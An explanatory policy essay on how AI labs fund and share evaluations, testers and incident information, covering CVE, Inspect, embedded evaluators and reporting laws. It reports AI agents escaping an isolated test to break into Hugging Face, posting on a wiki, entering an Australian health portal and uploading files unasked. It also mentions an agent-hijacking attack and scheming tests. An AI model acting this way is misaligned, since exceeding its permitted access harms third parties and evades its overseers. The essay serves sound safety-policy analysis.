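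On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that funding for the programme would lapse the next day. MeriTalk reported that MITRE told the board to expect damage to "national vulnerability databases and advisories, tool vendors, incident response operations" and critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, MITRE would have stopped adding entries and the website would eventually have closed, although old records would have stayed online elsewhere. Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reports that CISA extended the contract that night for 11 months.

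CISA later denied that money had been the problem. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* blamed "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before the contract lapsed. The scare still showed how much the programme depended on one government for funding, and several board members announced a new CVE Foundation to reduce that dependence. Technology companies made a similar point in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*.

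The companies that use the catalogue had little reason to pay for it while the government did, just as the other labs in the earlier example could wait for one lab to build the whole suite. Charging for access would be a poor solution here. The numbers are useful because everyone uses the same ones, so locking out non-payers would make the catalogue worse for those who paid. Companies do help with the work, though, and by the time of Hartman's statement, 453 organisations had authority to assign numbers themselves.

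The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. CSO reported that the board heard at a meeting on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis* cited unnamed sources who said that CISA appeared to have moved the programme to a protected line in its budget. But even the board couldn't see the terms of the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.

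Congress has considered making the arrangement more secure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. On 29 June the House Rules Committee cleared an amendment on CVE for consideration, according to runZero, a security company. In August, DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reported that officials saw some value in a firmer legal basis but didn't want rules that would stop the programme from adapting.

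The records still have quality problems, even though the programme's funding is secure. It had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day, and AI has contributed to the increase. CISA published a plan to improve quality that month. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes experts who liked the plan's aims but doubted that it would do enough. One complained that a growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable label for the affected software. Others have questioned whether CISA should keep running the programme after the agency's budget cuts. In November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) was still examining what the new framework would mean for businesses.

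### Why the causes are hard to separate

Each of these arrangements has combined several ways of getting companies to contribute.

| Case | Exclusion | Bundling | Compulsion | Shared liability or reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Untested, since every operator belongs | Inspections, failure reports and training | A regulator that can close plants | Both |
| FS-ISAC | Members-only system | Alerts, analysis and exercises | Regulators recommend joining | Some shared reputation |
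| Responsible Care | Possible, but unused in its first decade | Codes tied to trade association membership | None to join | Shared reputation |
| Aviation reporting to NASA | None | None | Penalties that a report can avert | Some shared reputation |
| CVE | None | None | Taxpayers fund it | None |

FS-ISAC is the best candidate for success through exclusion and bundling, though regulators also encouraged firms to join. INPO's success probably owes more to compulsion and shared liability, because an operator could hardly leave, whatever benefits its dues paid for. Responsible Care had bundling and a shared reputation but no real penalties, and its results were disappointing. King and Lenox suspect that it did worse than INPO because it lacked penalties. That is plausible, but there were also fewer nuclear companies and they competed less, and we can't tell from two cases which of these differences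 mattered most.

Better evidence would come from changing one feature of an arrangement while keeping the rest the same. For example, a sharing centre could start cutting off members that never file a report, and researchers could see whether the remaining members filed more. The CVE funding scare might have shown whether companies would pay for an open resource once its only funder left, but the government extended the funding within a day.

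Any of these arrangements would also have to be adapted for AI because there are so few leading labs. The chemical study covered about 1,500 companies, and the American nuclear industry had dozens of operators when it founded INPO. With fewer than ten leading AI labs, it should be easier to bring them all together to negotiate. But each lab would matter so much to the group that a threat to expel one may be hard to believe.

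AI systems also change faster. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, and the plant has usually changed little since the last visit. A lab may release several models in that time. A report about a confusing runway can stay useful for as long as the runway exists, but a report about an AI model may describe a system its developer has already replaced. CVE comes closest to this pace, and its quality problems suggest that a fast-growing AI incident database would need a large budget for checking entries.

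Secrecy is probably the biggest difference. American nuclear operators long sold electricity in protected territories, so they lost almost nothing by explaining to each other how to prevent a pump failure. A bank can warn others about a fraudulent email without revealing how it makes loans. An AI lab that reports how its model escaped a test may also reveal what the model can do and how the lab trained it. Removing the lab's name may not help much when only a handful of labs could have built such a model.

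## Evaluation suites and outside testers

AI labs share some of their testing despite this secrecy. They can use the same free software, some give the same outside testers access to their models, and in 2025 two labs tested each other's models. But they do most of the work in-house. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) describes how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each run their own framework for testing models before and after release.

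### Free software and a half-hidden benchmark

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote the Inspect software for its own tests and released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone copy and change the code. Researchers supply the tasks, and Inspect runs them on a model, provides tools such as a command line when needed, scores the answers and records each step. Outside groups have since contributed many ready-made tests.

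UK taxpayers pay for Inspect through the institute, which began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million for all its work. One lab's use of Inspect doesn't limit the others' use and may help them, because people who use the same software can compare results and fix one another's bugs. The government, like the single lab in the earlier example, wants the software enough to pay for all of it, because its own testers need it. Free riding by the labs therefore does little harm. But a feature that only the labs want may never get written unless one of them contributes it.

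AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose member companies pay dues. It tests whether a chatbot gives unsafe answers to requests in 12 areas, such as violent crime and privacy, and grades the model from poor to excellent. The first full version, released in December 2024, had 24,000 prompts. MLCommons published a sample of the half meant for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official test. Anyone can read the grades it publishes.

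Splitting the prompts makes cheating easier to spot. Suppose a model gives 72 unsafe answers to the 12,000 practice prompts and 120 to the 12,000 secret ones. If the two halves are equally hard, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the developer has probably tuned the model to the practice prompts.

Each official test carries a small risk of leaking the secret half, because the tester has to send the prompts to the model, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could record them. If that risk were 1% per test, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% after ten tests and 40% after fifty. One lab's use can therefore reduce the benchmark's value to the others even when most labs behave well.

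### Two labs test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They published the results in August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first joint evaluation of its kind. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some of the usual safeguards around their models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests.

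Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and less good at resisting attempts to get round their training. The Claude models did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others.

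This was a form of barter, with each lab contributing staff time and access to its models. Barter between two labs limits free riding, because each can see whether the other has done its share and can stop if it hasn't. Neither has to hand over its test suite. But the number of testing rounds grows quickly as more labs join. Two labs need two rounds, while six labs that all test one another need thirty. One central tester could cover all six models in six rounds.

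The extra rounds would add some variety to the tests. With thirty rounds, five outside teams would examine each model, and they would probably look for different things. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every productive idea for a test.

The exercise would have been more useful before release, when a lab can still change a model or hold it back. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of competition law may have limited the exercise to released models. An ordinary customer can already test a rival's released model, although without the relaxed safeguards.

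### Government testers

Government institutes often see models earlier. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the models it was considering for launch.

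OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's team at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer that the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

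OpenAI and its customers gained most from the government test, since the flaws were in OpenAI's product. Other labs couldn't reuse the finding, but they could learn from the general method, which OpenAI described publicly. A government test can therefore produce a private benefit for one lab and a smaller public good for the rest.

Taxpayers pay the institutes' staff. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US institute in fiscal year 2024, and that money had to cover more than testing. The agreements with OpenAI are voluntary, so the institutes depend on the company for access. A lab that wants a test also needs the institutes to have staff available.

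### Too few testers

A lab can copy Inspect in minutes, but experienced testers are scarce. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the labs were turning to a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. Even fewer people are suited to any particular test, because different tests need different expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments the company arranged for GPT-5 in areas as different as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and a good hacker may know little about biological viruses. Tests that use classified knowledge of weapons also need people with security clearance, which can take months to get.

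METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, shows how much demand can fall on one group. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, done in partnership with OpenAI in June 2026, and of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic in September. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, then began looking into incidents at Anthropic.

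Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit carried out the Hugging Face investigation, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. AI agents can help when testers are scarce, but they were a poor substitute for human testers in this case.

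When testers are scarce, the wait can matter more than the fee. Suppose one team takes exactly two weeks to test a model, and requests arrive at random. If the team is busy half the time, a lab waits one week on average before its test starts. The average wait rises to four weeks if the team is busy 80% of the time, and to nine weeks at 90%. Adding a second team would cut the nine-week wait to about two days.

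But each of the two teams would then be idle 55% of the time. To cover their wages, they would have to charge about 2.2 times the cost of each hour they worked. Every lab benefits from short queues but would rather somebody else paid for the idle time, so spare capacity has the same funding problem as a test suite.

Labs could bid for places in the testers' queue. Suppose two labs want the testers for the same two weeks, and waiting would cost lab A $3 million and lab B $1 million. Under the Clarke-Groves rule, A goes first and pays $1 million, which is what the delay costs B. Neither lab gains by lying about its cost of waiting, and the payment could help train more testers.

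This auction rewards commercial urgency, but Lab B may have the more dangerous model. Making B wait does the public no harm if B delays the release until the test is done, but it could do a lot of harm if B releases the model on schedule without the test. An organiser could reserve some places for models that do worryingly well on cheap automated tests. It would also need the labs to promise not to release their models until the tests are done.

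More money for testers won't help if labs refuse to give them access to models. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio said SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but that each lab would have to arrange this. METR's early work was informal. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, labs had given METR some non-public access and free computing power for pilot evaluations, but it wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access.

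### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". These *embedded evaluators* could watch a model during training and talk to the people building it. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

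Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the testing. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture expects to do similar work for other developers. Anthropic also said it was discussing a role for METR.

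OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from the assessors' own announcements and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Main task | Time or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
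| METR | Look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with a second assessment of monitoring planned |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able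 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors and considers the investigations valuable, but argues that they don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The assessors will see things that outside testers usually can't. Transluce, for example, will have access to at least one unreleased model and to models' raw reasoning. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

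Other labs will get only part of the benefit. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public version. These restrictions protect OpenAI's secrets, but they may remove the evidence a rival lab would most want to see.

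Secrecy can also make the shortage of testers worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both labs worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, a team that spends four months in each lab could do three assessments a year. If six labs each wanted two such assessments a year, they would need four teams. A big consulting company could supply separate teams more easily than a small non-profit.

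Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, the lab it was picked to evaluate. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They also opposed any payment that depended on an evaluator's findings.

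The theory of access fees assumes that a resource is equally good whoever pays for it. That's doubtful for an evaluator, who may judge a customer leniently to keep the contract. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but AFP quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". METR avoids this conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI will provide computing power, equipment and workspace.

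A pool would probably do more for independence than for costs. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that $50 million of that pays for methods and training that any lab could share, and the other $150 million pays for people's time. Six labs buying the same service separately would spend $1.2 billion a year. Pooling would cut that to $950 million, or about $158 million per lab. All of the saving would come from sharing the non-rival methods and training, and each lab would again have a reason to let the others pay for them.

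### When everyone uses the same tester

Sharing also creates a risk of *common failure*, which the models of provision leave out. A fault in a shared test, or in how a shared contractor runs it, can affect every lab that relies on it. In 2026 Meta and Google each traced unauthorised access by a model to tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. These cases show that problems at rival labs can have a common link, but they don't prove that sharing is more dangerous overall, because a lab that runs its own tests can make similar mistakes.

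The same thing can happen when a test misses a danger. Suppose three labs each have their own test suite, and each suite independently has a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. They could instead share one suite with the same 10% chance, or pool their money to build one with a 4% chance.

| Arrangement | Average number of labs that miss the danger | Chance that at least one misses it | Chance that all three miss it |
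|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate suites | 0.3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| One shared suite | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |
| One better shared suite | 0.12 | 4% | 4% |

Which arrangement is safest depends on what happens after a lab finds the danger. If labs keep their results to themselves and one mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, as in Gan's model of an AI race, the middle column matters most and sharing a suite looks better. If a lab that finds the danger would warn the others in time, the last column matters most and separate suites look much better. Labs that use different tests and share the results could therefore be safer than labs that share only the tests, though they would have to pay for three suites.

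Separate suites are rarely this independent, because researchers read the same papers and copy one another's ideas. If there is a 5% chance that the whole field has the same blind spot, the chance that every suite misses the danger is at least 5%, however many suites there are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very hard to design tests whose results apply much outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Every lab's tests could have that weakness even if the labs never used the same contractor.

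A sensible compromise would be to share a core suite and pay a second tester to repeat part of the work with different methods. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. After a failure, a shared contractor can protect all its customers with a single repair, but only if it finds the fault and its contracts let it warn them.

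### Who has paid

| Resource | Who pays | What labs that don't pay can get |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK taxpayers | Everything |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, with members' dues | Published grades and sample prompts |
| 2025 cross-testing | OpenAI and Anthropic, in staff time and access | Published results |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Taxpayers | Published findings and methods |
| Accenture's work at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Anything the evaluators publish |
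| METR's evaluations | Mainly donors | Published reports and methods |
| Transluce's work at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing power and workspace from OpenAI | A public report on released models |

None of these organisers relies on selling labs access to a finished test suite and excluding those that don't pay. MLCommons comes closest. Its members' dues also support its better-known benchmarks of computing speed, so it resembles a bundle, but companies may be joining for the speed benchmarks.

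Free riding would produce roughly this pattern, in which Anthropic is willing to spend heavily on people who will examine its own models, while governments and donors pay for much of what every lab can use. Other good explanations are that governments want their own tests for national security, non-profits refuse labs' money to protect their independence, and labs already spend a lot on their own tests. A pooled fund would show more clearly whether labs free ride, especially if each lab could see the others' contributions and use the results without paying.

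## Incident and threat information

A lab can pay someone to write better tests, but information about what went wrong inside a rival usually has to come from that rival. The rival may prefer to say nothing, because disclosure could embarrass it, lead to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets.

### Why dues don't produce reports

Suppose six labs each have one serious incident a year. A report is worth $1 million to each of the other five labs and costs the lab that writes it $3 million in staff time, reputation and legal risk. These figures are invented. The table shows one lab's net gain in millions of dollars if the other five all report.

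| Rule | Lab that reports | Lab that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| All six labs can read everything | 2 | 5 |
| The same, with dues of 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only labs that report can read | 2 | 0 |

Dues reduce both figures equally, so a lab still gains 3 more by staying silent than by reporting. FS-ISAC has the same problem, because its member banks pay for warnings but don't have to file any. Giving access only to labs that report solves it. Similarly, US airlines must contribute flight data before they can compare themselves with the industry average.

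Making access conditional on reporting works only if enough labs take part. With four labs, each member reads three reports worth 3 in total, which only just offsets what it loses by filing its own. With two or three labs, each would rather give up access than report.

It also penalizes labs with more incidents. A lab with three incidents a year would spend 9 on reports to read reports worth 5, so it would leave, and the others would lose their best source. The club could instead use its dues to pay 3 for each report. With one such lab and five ordinary ones, eight reports would cost 24, or 4 per lab. Each ordinary lab would gain 3 and the sixth would gain 1, so all six would have a reason to join. But payment encourages labs to pad the database with trivial reports, and no club could afford to compensate a member for a large lawsuit.

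It is harder to check that labs report their incidents, because a lab that files nothing may be hiding an incident or may have had none. Suppose hiding an incident saves a lab 3 units now, but the club excludes the lab if the incident comes to light, and each year of exclusion loses it 2 units. If half of all hidden incidents come to light, a three-year exclusion is just enough to deter hiding. If only one in ten does, the exclusion has to last 15 years, which is hardly a believable threat in such a young industry.

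### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading labs already have a private channel. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the novice trial, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as prompts that get round its safeguards (*jailbreaks*).
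- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A lab's own agents escaping from a test would fit awkwardly into this list. The second category covers attacks on models but not attacks by them, and the third includes autonomy as a capability rather than as an event that a lab must explain.

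At first, only members of the Frontier Model Forum could take part in its information sharing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Members may use what they learn only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. This restriction should make labs less afraid that sharing information will help a rival's business, though it would be hard to prove that a rival's engineers had used a warning for something else.

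In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information that the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May, it called the first year's results promising and said it was still working to bring in other companies.

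The Forum hasn't published how many reports its members filed, how many each one filed, or how quickly the reports arrived. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. If six members filed 60 reports in a year, each might have filed ten, or one might have filed 55 and the others one each. The Forum could truthfully say in both cases that its members had shared information, but the second would be a bad case of free riding.

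The Forum could publish the total number of reports and how many members filed at least five, without naming anyone or describing an incident. Its public accounts of the agreement don't mention a minimum contribution, so access seems to depend on membership rather than reporting.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse.

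| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| When | Continuously | Within a set time after an incident | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Labs, researchers and governments tell one another | A lab tells an authority | The lab works with whoever it needs |

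The distinction matters because labs would tell each other less about problems if doing so automatically created a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum keeps the two separate and, according to its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), has no part in mandatory reporting.

The brief also argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reporting does, because regulators might miss the serious anomalies if labs had to report every one. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Leaving near misses to voluntary sharing also brings back the problem in the six-lab example, because labs can most easily hide the near misses that no outsider has noticed.

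### What open databases can see

The AI Incident Database, set up by the non-profit Partnership on AI, is open to anyone. It contains thousands of reports, mostly from the press, about harm involving AI systems. Free riding doesn't threaten it, because it doesn't rely on labs for funding or for reports of their own incidents. But it mainly covers visible harm from products already in use, so a near miss inside a lab won't appear unless someone makes it public.

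The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to sort news stories into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might. Its automated entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classes the closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team as a hazard because it could make future harm more likely. Because the monitor relies on news stories, it can count a publicised reorganisation but miss an unreported incident such as an escaped AI agent.

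*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. It counts both events that caused harm and events that could have. Two databases with different definitions could show opposite trends in the same year.

A newer count covers only incidents in which an AI agent did something harmful that its operator hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. The ledger lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that are still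 secret.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill also describes a 24-hour limit for telling law enforcement about imminent danger to life. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it so that developers only have to report hacking that causes physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm.

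The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives these as five days after the company becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days after it becomes aware of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to authorities, not to the public or to other labs.

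Therefore, neither law creates a shared safety resource by itself. A report that stays in a regulator's files may lead to an investigation, but it won't help a rival lab fix the same weakness.

### Hugging Face as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which isn't a member of the Forum, tested all these arrangements. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation, but they broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend.

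The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the warnings OpenAI had before the attack. The table combines these warnings with dates from the companies' statements and from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which compiles its timeline from an OpenAI conference talk.

| Date in 2026 | What someone learned | Who learned it, and how |
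|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in testing were reaching the internet | A team inside OpenAI noticed |
| 27 June | Agents were moving around OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool alerted on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face worked it out together |
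| 21 July | The same | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings | OpenAI published a technical report |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the attack public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that it didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI didn't yet know about its own part in the attack, and contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attacker.

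Willison's timeline suggests that OpenAI didn't know what had happened until nine days into the delay that Tom's Hardware criticises in its headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A 15-day deadline that started when OpenAI understood what had happened would have changed nothing, since OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day. The more harmful delay came earlier, when people inside the company saw warnings and didn't take them seriously.

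No outside agreement or law clearly required OpenAI to pass on those warnings. The Forum's agreement was voluntary, and even a prompt report to its members would not have gone directly to Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers in August that the attack itself had not met the state's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53's list of reportable incidents mostly excludes events during evaluations. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, but the EU duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the main model involved was an internal one it had never released.

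Public information doesn't show whether the Forum's members learned more in private. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that industry executives were still publicly asking for details on 24 July, when OpenAI had promised a report but given no date. Either they hadn't learned enough through the private channel or they worked for companies outside it.

One older channel, the normal practice of reporting software vulnerabilities to the software's maker, did work. OpenAI told the maker of a piece of software about the flaws its agents had exploited, and the maker could then fix them for all its customers. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that there is no equivalent repair for a model's tendency to break out of tests.

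Incident response went less smoothly. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to use a model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders doing security work. Labs could arrange such access for likely victims in advance, probably at little cost.

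The full account took another five weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's document ran to 37 pages and a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research to 91. Both were free to everyone, so they added a lot to what other labs know. But OpenAI had limited the outside researchers' analysis to a short period, which was 7 to 13 July according to Fortune and 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Either range excludes the first warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

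### The disclosures that followed

Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. One public report may have prompted the others, or the companies may already have been investigating. Either way, the public learned within a few months about a kind of failure that had happened separately at several labs.

Outsiders found some of the incidents first. In early September a group of researchers published a report on about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

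OpenAI introduced the framework on 16 September, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways during training or evaluation. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. Rivals can read these reports without contributing anything. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. This goes beyond what California's law requires, but an analyst told CBS that the process was still "internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so the six reports could be most of what it found or a small sample.

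Another case shows why a deadline can matter. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Even if OpenAI had identified the breach on 31 August, a five-day deadline like the EU's would have expired on 5 September.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane admitted in October that the company should have been much faster. He promised to alert affected organisations as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had happened, but set no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He said some governments want to be told at the first suspicion and others only after a thorough investigation, and he supported laws to settle when companies should report. Requiring a short warning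 within days and a full report later could satisfy both groups.

The Australian breach also suggests that a club can't easily rely on catching members who hide incidents. OpenAI found the breach only by searching 50 petabytes of its own records after the Hugging Face attack. If it had never looked, or had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would have known.

### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara at an AI policy research organisation, appeared in September 2026. Kara argues that existing rules don't reliably make companies report such incidents, have outsiders investigate them or pass on the lessons. The public had learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, companies that the agents had breached, and the labs themselves. The brief has seven recommendations:

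1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.
4. Make it easier to tell which company's agent did something.
5. Specify what data labs must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" rules that protect labs when they report early and honestly.
7. Make labs plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

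The first two would probably have covered OpenAI's warnings in May and June. The next three make hidden incidents easier to discover, which conditional access depends on. Safe harbour makes reporting less risky for those who report, as NASA's scheme does for pilots. Sharing the lessons lets every lab learn from a private report to a regulator.

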